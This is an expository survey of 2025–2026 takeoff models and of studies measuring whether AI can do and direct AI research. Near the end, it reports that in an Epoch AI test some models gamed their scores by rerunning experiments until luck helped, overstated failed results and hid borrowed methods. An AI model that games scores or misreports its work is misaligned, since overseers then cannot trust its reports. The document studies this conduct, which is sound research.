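AI research on algorithms and AI research on chips can cause an explosion together even if each feedback loop is too weak to cause one alone. Suppose the chip budget is fixed, and the number of AI workers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency times the operations performed per dollar of chips. Suppose also that each doubling of cumulative research on algorithms yields 0.6 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling of research on chips yields 0.6 doublings of operations per dollar. Either loop alone would slow down. If the workers do both kinds of research, doubling the research in both fields yields 1.2 doublings of AI workers, more than the one doubling needed to keep growth from slowing. If the chip supply instead grew 3.3-fold a year regardless of what the AI did, growth in algorithmic efficiency would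 settle at sixfold a year and never explode.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of sectors across the economy. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, which the paper calls the technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, including the chips and staff it needs, which creates an economic feedback loop. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

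In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% is surprisingly low, which suggests that studying software alone could miss much of the feedback. But full automation of software research means that AI also directs it. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough. This condition could fail if AI did not learn to choose research problems. The six-year date matters less than the acceleration before it, because real feedback loops take time.

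### Loop times

In August 2026, Toby Ord of Oxford University showed how much this time matters, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Most takeoff models use differential equations, in which any improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to finish a new model or chip before it can help to produce the next one. Ord writes Tₙ for the duration of round n, which he calls the generation time, and Aₙ for the capability after that round. He then proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

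1. The total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Neither condition can compensate for the other. Loop times of 1/n shrink slightly too slowly, as in Moravec's linear case, so growth can't be singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Loop times of 1/n^1.01 shrink just fast enough that growth is singular even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

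These two examples also show that whether a loop eventually reaches infinity may matter little. If both loops start at A = 1 and time is measured in years, then after four rounds, or about two years, the non-singular loop has reached about 10⁶²⁰ and the singular loop about 3. The singular loop reaches infinity only after about a century.

If the loop has any minimum time, the first condition fails and growth can't become infinite in finite time, but it can still be very fast. Suppose, as in Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's models, that faster researchers shorten each round. Suppose also that every round doubles A, that the first round takes two years, and that each later round takes half as long as the one before until it reaches the minimum.

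| Minimum loop time | Gain after four years | Gain after six years | Yearly growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – | – |
| One month | 64-fold | about a billion-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Three months | 32-fold | 8,192-fold | 16-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 32-fold | 2-fold |

If each round took at least one month, growth would feel explosive to people living through it. Larger gains per round would make growth faster still, and it could even stay faster than exponential. But growth would be far slower if the minimum were one year, so the length of the minimum matters much more than whether the original model had a singularity.

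Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A round of improvement takes decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, and months if it requires better pretraining. An agent can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so this fast loop would probably run out of improvements unless the model also changed.

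Ord therefore expects growth to be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and then faster than exponential while automation shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before, and it would finally level off near some limit. He also points out that progress can be dangerous even if it doesn't accelerate after the initial speed-up. If AI made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

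Observers could easily misread the middle phase. If a capability measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity. No finite stretch of data can show whether growth will become singular without an assumption about what happens later. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their loop times, which would at least show whether the loop is still getting shorter.

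### More labour or more intelligence

An even more basic problem is that A measures efficiency, so models based on L = CA describe only its growth. Ord says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap.

A measure of capability wouldn't necessarily solve this. The average time an AI works before making a mistake can become infinite simply because the AI has stopped making mistakes on the tasks being measured, as with Hutter's chess program. The same applies to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

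*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work a unit of inference compute does on research tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. If the supply of chips is fixed, a software explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, there are more AI workers but they still can't do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

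Tadepalli estimates that one doubling of research input yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency and 3.45 doublings of the maximum research output that human bottlenecks allow. Both figures must be above 1 for an intelligence explosion. The efficiency figure is barely above 1 because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, and its 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulated draws, only the second (the capability condition) holds in 37%, and the capability condition fails in the remaining 14%. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat these shares as probabilities of an explosion.

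If only efficiency falls short, adding chips to steadily increase inference compute would turn slowing progress into steady exponential growth. But running more copies of the AI would not prevent a slowdown if capability falls short, because the tasks left to people would hold back research.

Larger training runs could help in that case, because they can expand what AI can do. Tadepalli's inputs imply that the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year, with 46% of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. Each doubling of the horizon is assumed to automate about 60% of the research work that only people can still do. On these figures, growth in compute alone would automate about three quarters of the remaining human work every year. That pace may be hard to sustain, because training compute has been growing faster than the total stock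 of chips. The estimate also assumes that AI can do any task shorter than its time horizon, but a short decision about what to research could be harder for AI than a long programming task.

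## December 2025 to November 2026: takeoff models that include the ability to direct research

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, included a separate term for judgement in a takeoff model instead of counting it as ordinary research labour. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Tadepalli did this, but their models both allow for AI that is good at most research and poor at directing it.

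### Taste multiplies experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a leading AI company through three stages.

1. AI takes over all the company's coding. The group calls such a system an automated coder.
2. AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. The result is a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs people for its research.
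3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Better coding gets experiments running sooner, while better taste makes each experiment worth more.

The model first combines coding with experimental compute to get X, the rate at which the company gets through experiments:

X = [a(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−a)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is coding labour, both human and AI, and a is the weight on compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as much coding. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87. Because σ is below 1, coding alone can raise X only up to a limit. The group is very unsure of that limit, with a 90% range from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

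Research input is then X multiplied by taste, written Q, and Jones's law becomes

dA/dt = δQXA^(1−β)

Taste has no such limit in this equation. Doubling Q doubles the pace of progress, however scarce the chips are.

A median human researcher has a Q of 1, and the company's Q is the average over everyone who chooses experiments. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own. An automated coder with poor taste therefore hardly changes Q, and people keep directing the research. As AI's taste improves, Q rises slowly at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and then faster once everyone follows its choices.

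The average probably gives too little weight to the few people who set the agenda. Their choices determine which experiments everyone else runs, but the model counts each of them as one researcher among many. If AI were better than most researchers but worse than those few, the model would show most of the direction as automated even though the most important part wasn't.

### How taste changes the takeoff

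The group needed to know how much research taste varies between people and how fast AI acquires it. It guessed that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about 3.7 times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. The model continues the curve above the human range, so an AI three times as far above the median as the top researcher would have a Q of about 50 (3.7³). No human researcher is that far above the median, so this figure can't be checked against one.

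To estimate how quickly AI's taste would improve, the AI Futures Project used historical data on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is reasonable if taste improves like other skills. But long records exist only for skills that can be scored, and AI tends to improve fastest at tasks with a clear score, so the method could easily overestimate how quickly AI's taste will improve.

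In the model, taste (Q) is proportional to effective compute raised to a power q. The median estimates are 0.248 for q and 0.315 for β. If AI already directs all the research and the company gets no more chips and no further gains from coding, taste doubles each time A rises about 16-fold. Each such rise makes ideas about 2.4 times as hard to find (16^0.315). Doubling taste doesn't quite make up for this, so the next doubling takes about 1.2 times as long. In general, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/q − 1) times as long as the one before.

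The next table keeps β at 0.315 and varies q. The first doubling takes one year in every row.

| q | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Five doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.0 | 31 years | never |
| 0.25 (median estimate) | 1.2 | 7.5 years | never |
| 0.32 | 1.0 | 5 years | never |
| 0.42 | 0.84 | 3.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.63 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |

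When q is above β, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without help from chips or coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happens in 38% of its simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last, roughly the ratio *AI 2027* assumed. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from this loop. At the other extreme, the explosion fizzles out and the company needs more compute to make further progress.

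Compute is used here for both experiments and training, and larger training runs produce AI with better taste. With q at 0.248, a 16-fold larger training run doubles taste even if nobody finds a better algorithm. At 3.3-fold growth a year, that increase would take about 2.3 years.

The equations can show how much chips and taste each contribute. Suppose A starts out growing threefold a year, AI makes all the research decisions, and coders are so plentiful that only experimental compute limits X. After three years, A has risen by:

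| | Fixed stock of chips | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taste stays the same | 10-fold | 180-fold |
| Taste improves with effective compute | 20-fold | 2-million-fold |

Better taste only doubles the gain on a fixed stock of chips, but it multiplies the gain about 10,000-fold on a growing one. More chips raise taste, better taste speeds up the algorithms, and better algorithms raise taste again. The 10,000-fold figure is far too precise, since it depends on the small gap between two uncertain estimates, β and q, and leaves out the time needed to retrain models. With q below β, growth would settle at a constant, extremely high rate if it never reached a limit, so it isn't singular. The top right cell is the closest case in this model to compute alone, and even that assumes somebody competent is already choosing the experiments.

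The simulation represents taste as a single number, Q, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn separate choosing problems from designing and interpreting experiments. If AI gets better at designing experiments but not at choosing problems, a rise in Q would reflect improvement in only some of these skills.

### From 2029 to 2027

The group adjusts the model's output by judgement before it publishes a forecast. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, moved the median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages. Lifland also thought the takeoff would be faster than in the model, and raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds factories or speeds up the wider economy.

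Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, had a median forecast of late 2029 for the automated coder. By April 2026, he had moved it to mid-2028 and Lifland had moved his own forecast by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that the speed-up was 2-fold, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The calculation leaves out taste. A company could have engineers who work 20 times as fast and still depend on a few people to decide what to build.

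The authors also raised their estimates of taste after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland increased the speed at which AI's taste improves by about a tenth, and the advantage of a top researcher from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. Even small changes like these matter near the border. With December's estimate of q and the same β, each doubling of taste takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. With the higher estimates that Halstead and Kokotajlo prefer, each doubling would be about 8% or 11% shorter than the last. The model's three authors therefore disagree about whether better taste could sustain an explosion by itself.

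In August, the model also began to simulate the training run a company needs before it can use its new algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

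Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. From these figures, they calculate that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists other forecasters who moved their dates after the same report, as well as many sceptics.

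This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research, but much weaker evidence that AI can direct it. In the group's own model, even the low end of the range for unlimited coding is a 2-fold speed-up, so faster coding could produce a 1.7-fold speed-up with people making every research decision. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good enough that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers. To get from faster coding to a superhuman researcher by 2027, AI's research taste has to improve almost as soon as its coding does.

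Kokotajlo had defended that link in December. He thought it was reasonable to guess that research taste would be improving significantly by the time autonomous agents made coding 10 or 100 times as fast. In a run of the model with his own settings, AI had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company when it made coding about ten times as fast. However, this tests the model against his intuition rather than data. If the link is weaker than he thinks, coding will keep improving until experiments limit progress, and the superhuman researcher will arrive later than the acceleration suggests.

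### The strength of a loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly a gain in AI capability today feeds into the next gain, without addressing how coding, taste and compute combine. They measure each link in the chain by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%.

For example, suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and that each 1% rise in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8%. Through capability, the 1% rise in efficiency then speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%. Efficiency also affects discovery directly, because old ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If this direct effect is a 0.7% speedup, discovery speeds up by 1.1% in total.

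The general rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products and compare the total with 1. The total is the exponent p in the growth law dA/dt = kA^p. It is above 1 here, so the growth rate rises. If AI were bad at choosing experiments and a 1% rise in capability sped up discovery by only 0.5%, the total would be 0.95 and the growth rate would fall. In Jones's law with AI workers, the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the loop through AI labour contributes λ, so the growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β.

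To apply the rule, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

- the returns to research, r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year
- the rise in research effort for each extra unit of capability
- the rise in capability for each proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. The missing middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Growth sustains its own acceleration if a model that scores one ECI point higher (the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) gives a company at least 15% more research effort.

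The actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 ECI points since the launch of Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. That is too high for comparison with the threshold, which refers to total research effort and so includes experimental compute, and the staff probably overestimated their productivity as well. To pass the threshold, research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

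The threshold is less certain than it looks because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The next table shows the threshold under other estimates of that speed, with research inputs still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
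| 10-fold (Epoch AI newsletter) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the generous estimate of 9% per point would already be enough, but a doubling of productivity, or about 4% per point, would not. The calculation supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop was probably too weak at the time, though the margin is unknown. They also say the effect per point has been rising.

Cunningham and colleagues include no separate term for direction and leave modelling taste to future work. An advantage of their approach is that a measured elasticity includes the effect of good or bad direction without anyone having to define it. But it describes only the current mix of human and AI work. A loop that is strong today could weaken if people still direct the research and can't keep up with the rest of the work, while a weak loop could become much stronger if AI learns to direct.

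### Loops without research

In one of the feedback loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more training compute, which produces more capable models. This is the "more training" version of compute alone, with a source of funding added. They show that it could produce acceleration without any improvement in algorithms.

They have no good estimate of how revenue responds to capability, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* offers one. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. A tenfold increase in training compute also adds about 15 points, so it would raise revenue about tenfold. If spending on training compute rose in proportion and chip prices stayed the same, the loop's strength would be almost exactly 1, the border between slowing down and speeding up.

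It probably won't stay there, since Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect revenue growth to slow. If revenue grows sixfold for every 15 points, the strength falls to about 0.78. The supply of chips and customers' money also limit how much companies can buy and earn. Still, a loop with a strength slightly below 1 could bring the total above 1 when added to the research loop. People would have to run the companies and their training runs, but wouldn't have to choose new research problems.

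Running more AI researchers looks less promising. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour kept bringing improvements. This suggests that the loop through extra inference compute is currently weak, at least for agents of that skill.

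An extreme example in their appendix shows how a shortage of chips could also limit what good research direction achieves. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to a million leaves capability unchanged, because there are too few chips to use the better algorithms. Multiplying compute alone by ten raises capability tenfold, and multiplying both by ten raises it a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on scale-dependent algorithms suggests a similar but far weaker effect.

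### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the research loop, so progress in algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's effect on the economy. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would mostly affect work that is easy to check, including software, games and parts of mathematics.

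Research taste is hard to classify as either a broad capability or part of the narrow loop. They suggest that AI might make measurable progress on algorithms but remain bad at major breakthroughs, or at "more amorphous" abilities such as vision and taste, which makes taste sound like a broad capability. But if better algorithms eventually require good choices of research problem, taste is also part of the narrow loop, and its absence would stop the acceleration in algorithms too.

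Their idea of a growth spurt is that progress may speed up impressively for a while and then stall. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part needed no compute at all, the whole process would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could only double. If the improvable part used 90% of the compute, efficiency could rise at most tenfold.

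AI would probably help most with the parts of research where a test takes little compute, such as making a model run faster. New network designs are harder because testing one may take a large training run. AI that is very good at optimising known methods could therefore produce a spurt of progress that would look, in measurements made at the time, like the start of an intelligence explosion. The spurt could then end when progress depends on choosing which unproven method to run on the available chips.

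### Two conditions that can't replace each other

Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead uses the task model of Aghion and colleagues, in which AI can do a share m of research tasks and people do the rest.

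The ceiling on research capacity is the same as in their model, S/(1−m)^(1/(1−σ)), where S is the number of human researchers. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model. With that value, unlimited compute can raise research capacity at most 5.9-fold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 366-fold if it can do 90%.

Tadepalli doesn't say that directing research is among the tasks left to people. That is an interpretation, and it makes the limits much lower if only the people who already did the remaining tasks can do them:

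| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if every researcher can do the rest | Limit if only the original staff can |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 90% | 366-fold | 37-fold |
| 99% | about 130,000-fold | about 1,300-fold |

These limits move as AI improves. Tadepalli assumes that the human share, 1 − m, shrinks as A^(−μ), while the AI labour available from a fixed stock of chips grows as A^η. The human limit therefore rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research capacity eventually grows only as fast as the slower of the two, so it grows as A^h, where h is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting this into Jones's law gives

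dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λh−β)

Growth accelerates if λh is greater than β. Since h is the smaller of two numbers, both must be large enough:

1. *Efficiency:* λη > β. The supply of AI labour must grow faster than ideas get harder to find.
2. *Capability:* λμ/(1−σ) > β. The limit set by human tasks must also rise faster than ideas get harder to find.

Meeting the second condition can't make up for failing the first. Suppose 1,000 researchers work with AI labour equal to that of another 1,000. Research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers until efficiency rises, no matter how many tasks AI learns.

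Dividing each left side by β gives the two returns, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07 and 3.45. The higher estimate has a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and both returns are above 1 in only 49% of simulated draws.

The efficiency return is lower in 80% of draws, and most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of this growth. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on falling prices for running models, which alone would give a return of about 1.4. Another estimate, with only one sixth of the weight, is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' measured progress that doesn't depend on scale. It alone would give a return of about 0.1. But it might be the most relevant of the four if the supply of chips stopped growing,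 because scale-dependent gains would then be much harder to get.

The estimate of the capability return is less certain than it looks. It depends on how much research consists of very long tasks, which Tadepalli estimates from a METR test suite. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks above one hour instead of four lowers the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has a similar effect, and doing both lowers it to about 0.5. If AI never learned to direct research, the human share would stop shrinking and the capability condition would fail, regardless of the other estimates.

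Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, and limits on that compute could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. The model also has no stage at which AI does all the research. It doesn't include an explosion driven by superhuman taste either, because in the model, an AI that chooses research directions better than any person is merely more efficient at that task.

### Two values for the same improvement

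| | AI Futures Project | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands for compute | Separate shares for training, experiments and AI coders | Training, experimental and inference compute | Inference compute only |
| What stands for direction | Research taste, which multiplies all experiments | No separate term; part of how strongly capability raises research effort | One of the tasks AI can't yet do (an interpretation) |
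| If only compute grows | With fixed taste, progress is faster but settles at a steady rate | Capability rises; it accelerates only if revenue buys compute fast enough | Research approaches the limit set by human tasks |
| If only direction improves | Growth accelerates in 38% of simulations | The research loop gets stronger until something else limits it | AI can do more tasks, but a fixed supply of AI labour limits progress |

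The models differ most on the value of better direction. In the AI Futures Project's equation, doubling taste doubles research input. In Tadepalli's, if direction is a tenth of all tasks and every task starts with the same input, doubling output on that tenth alone would raise total research capacity by only 6%. Unlimited output on it would raise capacity by 18%. In both models, losing most of the ability to direct research would slow research severely.

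*TasteVal* measures taste by how much experimental compute it saves, which is closer to the AI Futures Project's view. But even with unlimited coders, doubling experimental compute raises research input by at most 57% in that model (2^0.65), so doubling taste in the *TasteVal* sense is worth less than doubling Q. There may also be no single right value, because choosing experiments well can save compute on every project, but all of a project's compute can be wasted if the project itself was the wrong choice.

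## 2026: measurements of AI doing and directing AI research

The takeoff models differ on how much good direction is worth and how soon AI will provide it. Several 2026 studies address these questions, but they don't all test the same ability. An AI may be able to carry out an experiment somebody has specified, or improve a score somebody has chosen, and still be bad at choosing a worthwhile question and judging the answer. Epoch AI divides AI research into over sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Those ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, so studies that gave AI the work and examined the results are stronger evidence.

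### Carrying out a specified experiment

Anthropic's engineers now often direct and review code that Claude writes. In the second quarter of 2026, each of them contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at the company gets done. Others at METR disagree. The gain depends partly on how much of research is coding. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is 1, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research when coding has a weight of one half, and 1.7 times when it has a weight of one quarter.

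Claude has also become much better at open-ended coding tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, it succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified ones in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A task counts as a success if the program works, whether or not the experiment is worth running.

### Improving a given score

AI can do very well when a program scores the result. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites other tests in which agents beat human experts, for example at optimising models of about GPT-2's level. AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's autoresearch are also examples, since people chose their scores in advance.

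Inventing a new training method is harder, even with a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's first results from InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can make a discovery comparable to a recent human one. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. The models had to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, which meant thinking of ideas, writing the code, analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

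On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times it achieved only 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol knew about. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if they had succeeded. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also described their mechanisms at length while barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye think the repeats were probably reward hacking (gaming the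 score), but can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

More compute allows more repeats of an experiment, and so a higher best score by luck, which matters for "compute alone". If every repeat has the same true score and the results vary by chance, the best of 10 runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 100 about 2.5. An AI that judges its results by the best run would report larger discoveries as its compute grew, even if it had made none. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the work carefully, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

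Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Even when Fable 5 had the text of the paper, it couldn't match the original result. These runs mostly test whether AI can carry out a known idea, and they suggest that it still has trouble doing so when the idea is a new training method.

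The test has covered only one discovery so far. It also compares the models with a published success, SDPO, that many human teams would probably fail to match on the same budget. The exaggerated write-ups are harder to excuse, because an honest report of a failed experiment would still have been useful.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents research questions instead of a score to improve. Each was the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. One paper was about personas, and the other was about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model, further credits to run experiments on graphics chips, and access to the open web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top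 conference. The original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers.

| Reviewers' scores | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

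The reviewers found no good reason for the choice of data and experiments, and thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. They also found the writing dense and the results of limited interest. The agents proposed directions very similar to those of the original authors, so a lack of ideas wasn't the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, then rejected the ideas and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings.

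The agents also failed to act on criticism. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. Many of the comments matched what the human reviewers said later, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. AI could therefore recognise much of what was wrong with the research, but couldn't use that knowledge to redirect it.

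Both agents spent less than half of their credits for running the model, although they could see how much was left and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. They also finished with hours to spare, even though the papers didn't meet their own standards. A larger budget would probably have made no difference.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the software around the first model caused them. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The test was easier than directing research in one respect, because people had already chosen the question.

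METR has since added tasks that need judgement to its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published these tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though this doesn't show how close the models came. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, so this task comes closer than the NeurIPS projects to choosing a research question. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had led the NeurIPS study with Kirgis, said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

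The same update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's original time-horizon plot had shown the length of task that AI can do doubling every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every four months, that would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The larger uncertainty is whether a long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is good evidence of an ability to direct research.

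In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This doesn't establish that AI directed the research, because "led" included work under human supervision, and a person could still have chosen the question and decided whether to trust the answer. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, which is a weakness because the models in Epoch AI's test overstated what they had achieved.

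Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would pass 50% in February 2027 and reach 100% a year later. But this assumes the last part of the work is as easy to hand over as the first. If companies keep the hardest decisions for people, the share could rise quickly to 80% or 90% and then stay there for some time.

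### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

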